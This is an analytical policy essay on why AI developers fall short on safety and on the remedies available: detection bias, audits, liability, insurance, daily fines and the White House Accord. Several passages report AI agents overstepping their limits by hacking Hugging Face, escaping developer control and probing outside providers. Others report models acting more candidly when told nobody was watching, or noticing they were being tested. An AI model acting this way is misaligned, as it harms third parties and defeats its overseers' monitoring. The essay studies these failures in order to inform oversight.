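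The 2026 elections may provide another test of the industry's influence. An exit poll cited by NDTV Profit found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, so politicians now have more to lose by siding with the industry. If states soon restore the provisions they dropped, even though regulators have no more money or expertise than before, industry influence probably kept those provisions out. If the new laws pass but regulators still lack the staff to use them, money and expertise will look like the more important limits on enforcement.

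## What each side can and cannot observe

In 2026 California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital, about 90% of all venture capital in the United States, according to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). About half the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. People who blame incentives see two companies under great pressure to repay investors. People who blame enforcement see a state that could lose tax revenue if it regulates those companies strictly. Both readings are reasonable, and the figure doesn't show which matters more.

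Many facts about safety shortfalls are ambiguous in this way, because each explanation depends on something that outsiders can't see.

| | What its supporters can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive explanation | prices, revenue, release dates, policy changes, public statements | trade-offs inside the company, and what it would have done without rivals |
| Enforcement explanation | laws, regulators' budgets, fines, detected violations | undetected violations, and what companies would do if they expected punishment |

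Suppose a developer cuts its testing from six weeks to two and releases a model three days before a rival does. The timing suggests that competition caused the cut, but the developer might have made the same cut without a rival. No regulator fined it, which suggests weak enforcement, but it might have accepted a fine to release earlier. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know what the developer would have done if it had no rival or had faced a fine, and neither happened.

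Public statements don't provide the missing information. OpenAI has said it does not believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. We can learn from this what OpenAI thinks the danger is, but not how much revenue it would give up to reduce that danger, or whether it would slow down only if a law made its rivals slow down too.

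### Why four known violations could mean ten or forty

Regulators and journalists count the violations they find, and that number depends on how many occur and how hard people look. Suppose developers have 100 safety obligations between them. If they violate 40 and outsiders detect 10% of violations, four will be known. If they violate ten and outsiders detect 40%, four will also be known, even though there were only a quarter as many violations.

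Better monitoring doesn't immediately resolve this, because developers may change their behavior in response. The table shows what could happen in each industry if the chance of detection doubled.

| Case | Actual violations | Chance of detection | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many violations, weak monitoring | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Detection doubles, developers change nothing | 40 | 20% | 8 |
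| Detection doubles, violations fall by a quarter | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Detection doubles, violations fall by three quarters | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Few violations, strong monitoring | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Detection doubles, developers change nothing | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Detection doubles, violations fall to three | 3 | 80% | about 2 |

If the detection rate doubles from 10% to 20%, known violations fall only when developers cut actual violations by more than half. If actual violations fall by a quarter, from 40 to 30, known violations rise from four to six, and a newspaper could report a 50% increase even though conduct had improved.

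A fall in known violations can also be misleading, because developers may have become better at hiding them. If inspectors expect to catch 20% of violations but developers learn to conceal most of the evidence, inspectors might actually catch only 5%. They would then find only two of 40 violations, the same number as in the table's success story.

Criminologists call unrecorded offences the dark figure of crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, applied the idea to 18 incidents in which AI systems departed from their rules, and found several signs that the record was incomplete:

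- OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases.
- Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents it eventually disclosed.
- Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that agents had been probing outside data providers in March 2026, and possibly in November 2025, when the earliest known activity had been in May.

A second search by an outside laboratory can help estimate how many incidents a developer missed. Suppose the developer finds ten incidents in its own logs, the laboratory finds eight, and two appear on both lists. The developer caught two of the laboratory's eight, or 25%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its ten are a quarter of the total, which is probably about 40. This works only if the searches are independent. If both find the most obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, the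 true total is higher.

### Why the most open developer can look the worst

Disclosure bias arises when a developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds gives critics more evidence to use against it than a less open developer does. Suppose one developer has 20 failures, finds 90% of them and publishes all 18. Another has 60 failures, finds 30% of them, also 18, and publishes half. The public sees 18 failures at the first company and nine at the second, although the second has three times as many failures as the first.

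*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their products are biased, since a company that invests more in detection will find more violations. Media coverage also distorts the record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) observes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and the kinds of harm that journalists report. A small developer that gets no press coverage may therefore appear to have had no incidents.

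Comparing one year with the next is also difficult. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents combines three things: how much people use AI, how often it does harm each time they use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Suppose agents carry out one million tasks in a year and cause harm in one task out of 10,000. If outsiders hear about 10% of these cases, there will be ten reports. If the number of tasks doubles the next year and outsiders hear about 15% of the cases, there will be 30 reports, although each task is as dangerous as before.

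Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at trends, because a stable bias affects each year equally. If a developer always publishes half of its failures, a doubling in published failures still means failures doubled. But the bias was probably not stable in 2026. Public attention rose sharply after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI began a review of huge volumes of old agent logs that it expected to take months. Its incident count could keep rising during that review even if its agents were causing no new incidents.

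OpenAI's objection that California singled it out is partly fair, because its admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times became evidence against it. A company that had never searched for such incidents would have had no number to disclose. But openness doesn't make the incidents acceptable, and California disputes how open OpenAI has been. According to the Associated Press, California says in its complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency.

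Scorecards based on public documents, like the one by Wang and colleagues, can have the opposite bias, because publishing more can only help a company's score. A developer could rank first for published safety practices and also have the most known incidents, and we couldn't tell from either result whether it was safer than its rivals.

### Who chooses what outsiders see

Inside information would help, but someone always selects what outsiders see. The main sources differ in who selects it and in how much they reveal about a company's reasons.

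| Source | Who selects the information | What it shows best | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas and court discovery | investigators ask, company lawyers search, judges settle disputes | messages, budgets and records of decisions | strong, if it includes internal messages |
| Incident reports | the developer, within a legal definition | what happened and when | weak |
| Government testing institutes | the institute chooses the tests, the developer usually grants access | how a model behaves | almost none |
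| Outside evaluators | usually the developer that hires them or lets them in | a model's behaviour, and sometimes logs and safeguards | weak |
| Whistleblowers | the employee | warnings and arguments inside the company | strong but partial |

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026) that discovery in California's case could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that court cases can reveal a lot about secretive technology companies, but only if the parties don't settle before trial. A settlement might change how OpenAI runs its tests without the public learning why the old tests were unsafe.

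By the time it sued, California had received only "a few dozen external communications" in redacted form, according to a passage of the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Even unredacted, external messages would reveal little about motive, because staff usually argue about costs and deadlines among themselves. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to Myrow.

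In October 2026 the FTC also demanded documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it planned to send demands to other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Documents from other organisations are particularly useful because the developers don't control them. For example, if a testing contractor kept its own emails, investigators could check whether it had warned a developer about a faulty test.

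Alabama went further and asked OpenAI to name everyone there who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. With that list, investigators would know whom to interview and could find out whether anyone had warned managers before July. But employees who expect their names to reach a state prosecutor may stop putting concerns in writing, which would leave less evidence for the next investigation.

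Incident reports are more regular than lawsuits, but they cover less. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, though they leave the legal question to others. In Europe, companies must send some reports to national authorities and others to the AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish them. A report might also describe in detail how an agent escaped but omit that a manager had rejected a request for better monitoring.

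Government testing institutes can measure failure rates because they run their own tests and count the successes as well as the failures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) ran 122 tests of agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests (about 8%). OpenAI's figure of 80 has no such denominator. However, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and mistakes in some prompts left them with no permitted way to finish the task, so 8% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The tests also can't show whether commercial pressure made the models more likely to misbehave.

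The institute and private evaluators such as METR usually test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot confirm the safety claims that regulators now want companies to prove. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that people investigating an incident without full access to the system often depend on its provider's goodwill for lasting evidence. Transluce avoided this problem by using traces that agents had left in public places, but these show only the agents' actions, and only those that left a trace.

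Whistleblowers can describe the argument that came before a decision, as one OpenAI employee did about the rushed testing of GPT-4o. But employees who agreed with a decision rarely call a journalist, so the public hears mostly from those who objected. An engineer who objected to a release may also not have seen the legal or financial advice behind it. An account is much more convincing when several employees give it separately or when one provides documents.

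### When outside tests can establish compliance

A regulator with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't inspect how the model works or how the company built it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this kind of evidence is enough to keep non-compliant companies out of a market without driving away compliant ones.

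In one scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that is worth more if its model does well in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that, on average, a company would lose money by entering with a non-compliant model and make money by entering with a compliant one. Companies know whether their own models comply, so those with non-compliant models stay out and the regulator does not have to catch them.

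Suppose that the fee is $15 million and a company that passes the test earns $250 million. If a bad model has less than a 6% chance of passing by luck, its expected earnings are below the fee, so the company should not take the test. (Singh and colleagues used the same ratio of fee to maximum earnings in one of their experiments.) If passing were worth $40 billion, the same fee would deter companies with bad models only if those models had less than about a 1 in 2,700 chance of passing. Larger potential earnings therefore require either a much more accurate test or a much larger fee, so the strength of evidence a test must provide depends partly on developers' incentives.

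Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can exist only if no random mixture of failing models would pass. (Mathematically, the set of failing results must be convex. It must also be closed, a condition that concerns borderline cases.) Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 65% of dangerous requests about chemistry and at least 65% of those about hacking. Model A refuses 90% of the chemistry requests and 50% of the hacking requests, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. But if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, the combination refuses 70% of both kinds and passes, although the company has improved neither model. A determined user could repeat a hacking request until it reached Model A, which is more likely to answer.

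The regulator could raise the standard to keep the mixture out, but then it would also reject an honest developer's model that refuses 70% of each kind, because the test results look the same. It could instead require an average of 75% across the two kinds of request. Model A, Model B and the mixture all average 70%, so they would all fail. But a model that refused every chemistry request and only half of the hacking requests would pass. Many safety rules are checklists, in which a model must meet every requirement separately. Checklists are often open to this sort of mixing, even when each requirement would be enforceable by itself.

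Singh and colleagues tested their ideas on simulated data and on software that classifies pictures of birds, not on frontier developers. Their model also assumes that one company's profits don't depend on what its competitors do, so it leaves out the race between developers that is central to the incentive explanation.

Testing a frontier model's answers cannot show whether its developer keeps many important promises, such as those about how well it guards the model's weights or monitors its internal tests. A model may also behave differently when it seems to recognise a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 was more candid when testers told it that nobody was observing it, and that the written reasoning of one of Google's Gemini models mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) is about AI tools for lawyers, but its conclusion that the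 failures found through black-box tests are a minimum also applies here, because some failures never show up in the output.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Similar laws that start on different dates offer one test. Researchers could compare developers covered by a new law with those that aren't, before and after the law starts. If the violation rate fell from 40% to 25% among covered developers and from 40% to 35% among the others, the law would probably account for 10 points of the 15-point drop. This assumes that competition changed equally for both groups, which is doubtful if the law covers only the largest companies. Comparing states is less useful than comparing companies, because a developer usually sells the same model in California and New York, and a safeguard it adds for one state protects people in the other.

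The EU's duties for developers of the most advanced models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them, so the threat of punishment changed while the companies and their legal obligations stayed the same. If the companies' hidden safety work improved soon after enforcement began in August 2026, and competitive pressure had not eased, that would support the enforcement explanation. However, the Hugging Face attack happened just before that date, so companies might have improved anyway. Researchers could partly allow for this by checking whether companies improved more on duties that the Commission can enforce than on similar promises that it can't.

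Random audits would be better still, as the Danish and Gujarat experiments showed. An auditor who examined 20 of the 100 obligations in the earlier example, chosen at random, would expect to find eight violations in the bad industry and two in the good one. The auditor would find five or more about 97% of the time in the bad industry, but only about 3% of the time in the good one. An audit of this size would therefore usually tell the two industries apart, although their public records are identical, provided the auditor can recognise violations.

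Surprise audits measure how common violations are. To learn whether expecting an audit changes behaviour, the regulator would have to tell some randomly chosen teams about an audit well in advance. It could then compare releases made when a rival was close with those made when none was. The violation rates in this table are invented, but they show the patterns to look for.

| Main cause | No audit, no close rival | No audit, close rival | Audit, no close rival | Audit, close rival |
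|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 38% | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Incentives | 10% | 40% | 8% | 36% |

If weak enforcement is the main cause, the audit makes a large difference whether or not a rival is close. If incentives are the main cause, a close rival makes a large difference and the audit achieves little. Audits might also work well until a rival gets close and then stop working, which would mean that the penalty was large enough for ordinary pressure but too small for a race. The regulator would have to keep penalties constant to separate the effect of detection from the effect of larger fines.

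Internal records of release decisions could show what managers thought they were giving up. Investigators would also need records of releases without a shortfall, because people at a company probably mention competitors before almost every launch. If managers cited a rival's plans in eight of ten releases with a shortfall and in eight of ten without one, rivalry would explain little. If they cited those plans in only two of the ten without a shortfall, rivalry would look much more important. Investigators could make the same comparison for how often managers said that no regulator was likely to check.

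Changes of plan would be especially useful evidence. If a team cut its scheduled testing from six weeks to two the day after a rival announced its own model, the original schedule would be a good guide to what the company would have done without the rival. If a team restored a cancelled test after learning that a regulator would ask for the results, we would have a good idea of what enforcement could achieve. Staff write schedules to organise their work, usually before anyone needs an excuse, so a dated schedule is often better evidence of motive than the company's later explanation.

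## The policies each explanation supports

Under the condition in the first section, a company complies when the cost of complying, C, is less than the expected penalty, p(F + L). Each policy below changes at least one of these terms. Liability, subsidies and agreements to slow down address incentives, while audits, whistleblower protection and daily fines address weak enforcement.

Most of the policies are still proposals. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in late 2026 that Congress had not yet passed any of the bipartisan bills on audits, incident reports and shutdown powers, although several states had passed their own laws.

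### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm, so it works like a larger penalty F. The probability p is then the chance that somebody is harmed and wins in court. A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt, while a court can award damages even if no safety rule covered what the developer did.

Ordinary damages are a weak deterrent to the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. To get around this, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk.

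Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of doing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it can ignore the other $900 million. Now suppose the same fault has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident first. If a court would then add $9 billion of punitive damages, which the developer could pay, the developer's expected loss rises by the remaining $900 million.

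Weil's proposal works only if smaller incidents usually come before disasters and have the same causes. The court would also have to estimate the chance of an event that never happened. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal needs a change in the law. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the smaller incident did $50 million of damage, $9 billion would be 180 times the compensation.

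Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower kind of liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes their AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Existing hacking law is difficult to use because prosecutors must show that the developer knew about a particular break-in, and the bill would remove that requirement. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to risk prison, which might deter a manager who would let shareholders pay a fine. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

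Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some compensation and make the developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover, and an insurer estimates the yearly chance of a full payout at 1% without a certain safeguard and 0.4% with it. The safeguard would cut a fair annual premium from $100 million to $40 million, so the developer would have a financial reason to spend $50 million on it.

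But the insurer has to know whether the safeguard works. If it can't tell and charges every developer $70 million, developers save nothing on premiums by installing the safeguard. And no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. Since 1957, American law has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but has also capped their liability, which leaves the public exposed to losses above the cap. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires frontier developers to carry insurance.

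### Subsidies for safety work

A subsidy directly lowers a company's cost of making its AI safe. In Tsoy's model of a provider and the businesses that build on its AI, fines and subsidies both raise spending on safety. Fines reduce the companies' profits, while subsidies raise profits but cost public money. The best recipient depends on who is already spending. If the businesses pay for some of the AI's safety training, a subsidy to them raises total safety spending. If they leave it all to the provider, the subsidy should go to the provider, and the government could recover part of it by taxing the companies that benefit.

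Subsidies are better suited to funding research and testing facilities than to persuading developers to delay releases. If a developer would lose $200 million by releasing after a rival, the government would have to cover that loss to persuade it to wait, and the rival would soon ask for the same payment. The government would also have to check how subsidies were spent, because a developer could claim the money by giving existing engineers a new job title.

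Public testing is a kind of subsidy because it gives developers expert evaluation they would otherwise have to buy. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed continuous testing by government and independent experts in October 2026, as well as public-private partnerships to build defensive AI tools. Her plan would also require audits before release, so it draws on both explanations.

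### Agreements to slow down

A developer loses much less by delaying if every serious competitor delays too. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea two days later.

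American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay releases. The law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint delay looks much like that. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

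Congress could pass an exemption, but Hawley told a Senate hearing in September that he opposed one and wanted no more collusion between AI companies. His worry is reasonable, because a few leading developers allowed to agree on a delay could use the same meetings to keep prices up or shut out a challenger. A regulator could avoid most of this risk by ordering the delay itself, since the companies would then have no need to agree on one.

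Cheating is the other difficulty. Suppose two developers promise to wait six months, and either could gain $200 million by secretly carrying on. If discovery would end the agreement and cost the cheat $500 million, cheating pays unless the chance of discovery is above 40%. Training happens in data centres that rivals can't enter, so the agreement would need inspectors. It would also need to cover Chinese developers, or the American companies would still fear losing their lead.

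### Outside audits and licensed private regulators

An outside audit raises p, the chance that somebody finds a violation. Of the three states with broad frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires one. Its SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam). California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

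Two other California bills take a softer approach. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That would have increased checking but weakened liability. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

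A weak standard limits what an audit can achieve. If a developer's framework promises to "consider" outside testing, an honest auditor can certify full compliance after managers discuss the idea at one meeting and reject it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, partly deals with this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of outside checking:

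- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This goes well beyond checking documents, but it could permit large risks. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $10 billion.

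A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend work on the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal allowed only with new findings. In the condition, the verifier raises p and the threat of suspension raises F.

Licensed verifiers resemble the private inspectors in the regulatory markets that Bova and colleagues modelled. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such markets in a paper first circulated in 2020. They hoped that competition between private regulators would produce better ways of checking AI than a government agency could invent alone.

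The private regulators might instead compete to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire their own verifiers, the arrangement that the Gujarat auditor experiment replaced. Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, but the developers would still be their clients. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* found the same conflict of interest in Anthropic's draft bill, which might let developers pay their evaluators' salaries. Lawmakers could fix this in either bill by having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund.

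Some critics object to the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint that the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk. Redacting the public version of a report keeps secrets from readers, but a careless verifier that also works for a competitor could still leak them.

### Evaluators inside the company

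In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could watch the internal tests that a check just before release would miss.

Occasional visits are likely to miss short events. Inspectors who came on ten random days a year would have only about an 8% chance of being present during a particular three-day test. An evaluator who worked on site every day would do much better, though office hours might not be enough, since the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, 11 July 2026.

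An embedded evaluator makes violations more likely to be detected, but a developer that breaks a voluntary pledge risks only its reputation. The evaluator can damage that reputation only by speaking publicly, and the company can end the arrangement by withdrawing access to its offices. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. Critics worry that these examiners come to see things as the bankers do, but they at least answer to an agency with legal powers. AI evaluators would be more independent if they could report to a regulator without the company's permission and the company could not remove them for doing so.

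### Whistleblower protection and rewards

Employees can expose problems that no inspector saw, but only if they can bear the consequences. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the whistleblower protections New York dropped from the RAISE Act had covered contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. Connecticut has a narrow law on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection (Tam).

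Rewards would give employees a financial reason to report violations, in addition to protection from some of the losses they risk by speaking up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. If AI regulators copied those terms, someone who exposed a violation in California would receive nothing from a single maximum fine of $1 million, because it would not exceed the threshold. Someone who exposed the violation behind the $1.2 billion European fine in the earlier example would receive at least $120 million.

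Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million of company shares by speaking up, and the case has a 10% chance of succeeding. A $120 million reward would be worth an expected $12 million, more than the engineer would lose. If the reward were instead 10% of a $90 million fine, or $9 million, it would be worth an expected $900,000, and an engineer who thought only about money would keep quiet.

Rewards for reporting violations attract some false accusations, which take up investigators' time. They can also encourage an employee to delay reporting until the violation and the likely fine have grown. Paying more for early reports would reduce that problem.

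### Fines that grow every day

Cooley reports that the maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act fell before the act was final, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would keep the lower figures but charge them daily. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million in 30 days. The bill would also require annual outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings.

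Federal lawmakers have proposed daily fines too. The table lists the New York bill and three from Congress, none of which had become law.

| Bill | Daily fine | Reason for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0 | up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | violating New York's AI safety rules |
| FRONTIER Act | up to $1 million per violation | breaking the duties on reporting, audits and verification |
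| FRONTIER Act | up to $10 million per violation | defying an emergency order |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (2026) | at least $100,000 | releasing a model without giving the National Security Agency access 21 days earlier |
| A 2025 Senate bill on federal evaluation | at least $1 million | refusing to take part, or deploying a model without complying |

The details of the last two come from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

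In the first section's example, a developer could save $20 million by skipping six weeks of outside testing. If a court counted 42 days of violation at $1 million each, the fine would be $42 million, and testing would be cheaper than the expected fine if the chance of punishment was above 48%. But in a close race, where the delay would cost $200 million, even a certain fine of $42 million would be too small, and so would the $126 million fine that results from charging $3 million a day. A court might instead count every day that the untested model stayed on sale, and the fine would then reach $200 million after 200 days at the lower rate or 67 at the higher one.

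Daily fines therefore suit cases where a safeguard is missing for months, and they give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. They do little about a brief event. If a developer's agents attacked another company for three days, the fine would be $3 million at the first-violation rate.

Some senators want more emphasis on prevention. Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that Schatz wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. In September, Warner criticised a bipartisan Senate proposal for relying too much on reports after an incident, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

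Negotiators on the bipartisan proposal had also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable care and send government auditors to test products. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to become law because Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules.

### The White House Accord and the case for self-policing

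Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump presented the accord's internal controls, board committees and outside auditors as a way for the companies to "self-police", the Associated Press reported, and said he would name someone to oversee it.

Supporters of self-policing argue that developers understand their systems better than any official does and can change a safeguard in a week, while Congress might take years to change a law. CSIS found that companies prefer flexible frameworks because their products and business models differ, but cautioned that this preference does not necessarily mean they want less safety. Roger Williams, a Republican congressman, said the government should start by letting the private sector compete and make AI grow (The Straits Times). Opponents of new rules also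 fear that restrictions would let China take the lead, and Trump argues that existing laws already let the government prosecute technology companies.

These arguments leave out some ways an accord can help. Six companies signed at once, so each has less reason to fear doing safety work that its rivals skip. A board committee may also give engineers somewhere to take a warning that their manager has ignored. If most shortfalls are honest mistakes, better internal controls could prevent many of them without fines.

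Critics think voluntary promises are too easy to escape. Thirteen days before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that the companies' earlier pledges "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a national law that lets states go further. Hawley objects to AI companies having any role in writing the rules.

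The accord makes violations more likely to be detected if the auditors are good, but it doesn't increase the fines for them. An auditor could warn a company not to release a model, but the company could legally release it anyway. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began without sanctions, and its members improved no faster than other companies.

The promises could still gain some legal force. If a signatory falsely told customers that it was following the accord, a state could sue it for misleading the public, as California has sued OpenAI over other statements. A company can reduce that risk by saying very little about what it does.

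### Why the two groups of policy depend on each other

Suppose again that a developer gains $400 million by skipping a safeguard. The table shows the developer's expected penalty for different fines and chances of being caught, leaving out any loss of reputation.

| Fine | Never caught | Caught 10% of the time | Caught 50% of the time | Always caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
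| $300 million | $0 | $30 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| $1.2 billion | $0 | $120 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| $5 billion | $0 | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

A developer that gains $400 million by not complying will comply only if the expected penalty is higher than that. If nobody catches it, even a $5 billion fine has no effect. A $300 million fine has no effect even if detection is certain, because the developer can pay it and keep $100 million. A subsidy that cut the gain to $250 million would make the $300 million fine a deterrent, but only if the chance of detection was above 83%.

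Policies that change incentives need evidence that only checking can provide. A victim who sues has to show what the developer did, and an insurer has to know which safeguards exist before it can set a premium. Checking, in turn, has to have consequences for the developer. Even if an auditor correctly reports the same missing safeguard three years in a row, the public is no safer unless someone makes the developer install it.

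Legislatures can raise fines with one vote, but building a team of inspectors takes years, so fines may grow faster than the ability to impose them. New York has partly prepared for this through the RAISE Act, which created an office in the Department of Financial Services funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, currently every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These summaries could reveal problems with unreleased models, although the developers write them.

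The federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the federal office then had too few staff, the probability of enforcement (p) could fall even though the national fines were larger.

### What stricter policies cost

Heavy fines can discourage companies from reporting their own failures. Suppose a developer finds a violation in its logs, and the fine is $100 million whether it reports the violation or gets caught. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, staying silent has an expected cost of $20 million, which is $80 million less than reporting. Doubling the fine increases that difference to $160 million.

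A regulator can reverse this by fining companies much less if they confess, perhaps $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. This works well for mistakes, which usually gain a company little. But a company that made $400 million from a deliberate violation could confess, pay the $10 million fine and still be $390 million ahead. The regulator could demand the $400 million as well, but then the company would have little reason to confess.

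Strict rules can also drive companies out of the market. In Tsoy's model, a provider that earns $500 million in fees would accept a rule that cost it $200 million but would leave rather than spend $600 million. Requiring businesses to meet a level of safety they already meet changes nothing, which is a danger for laws that copy existing practice. A moderate requirement on the provider can raise the whole industry's profits when the businesses that use its AI model are also investing in safety, because the provider would otherwise spend too little on safety.

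Tsoy assumed perfect enforcement and left out catastrophic risk. His main measure of economic welfare also excludes the harm accidents do to consumers, so the best rule for a frontier model could be much stricter than his results suggest. A regulator might even want a provider to leave the market if the provider can't make a very dangerous model safe.

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $2 million audit is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion a year and 4% for one that earns $50 million. RAISE Act 2.0 would nevertheless cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. That is sensible, because a well-funded start-up with few customers can train a dangerous model, and a company that has spent $1 billion can afford an audit.

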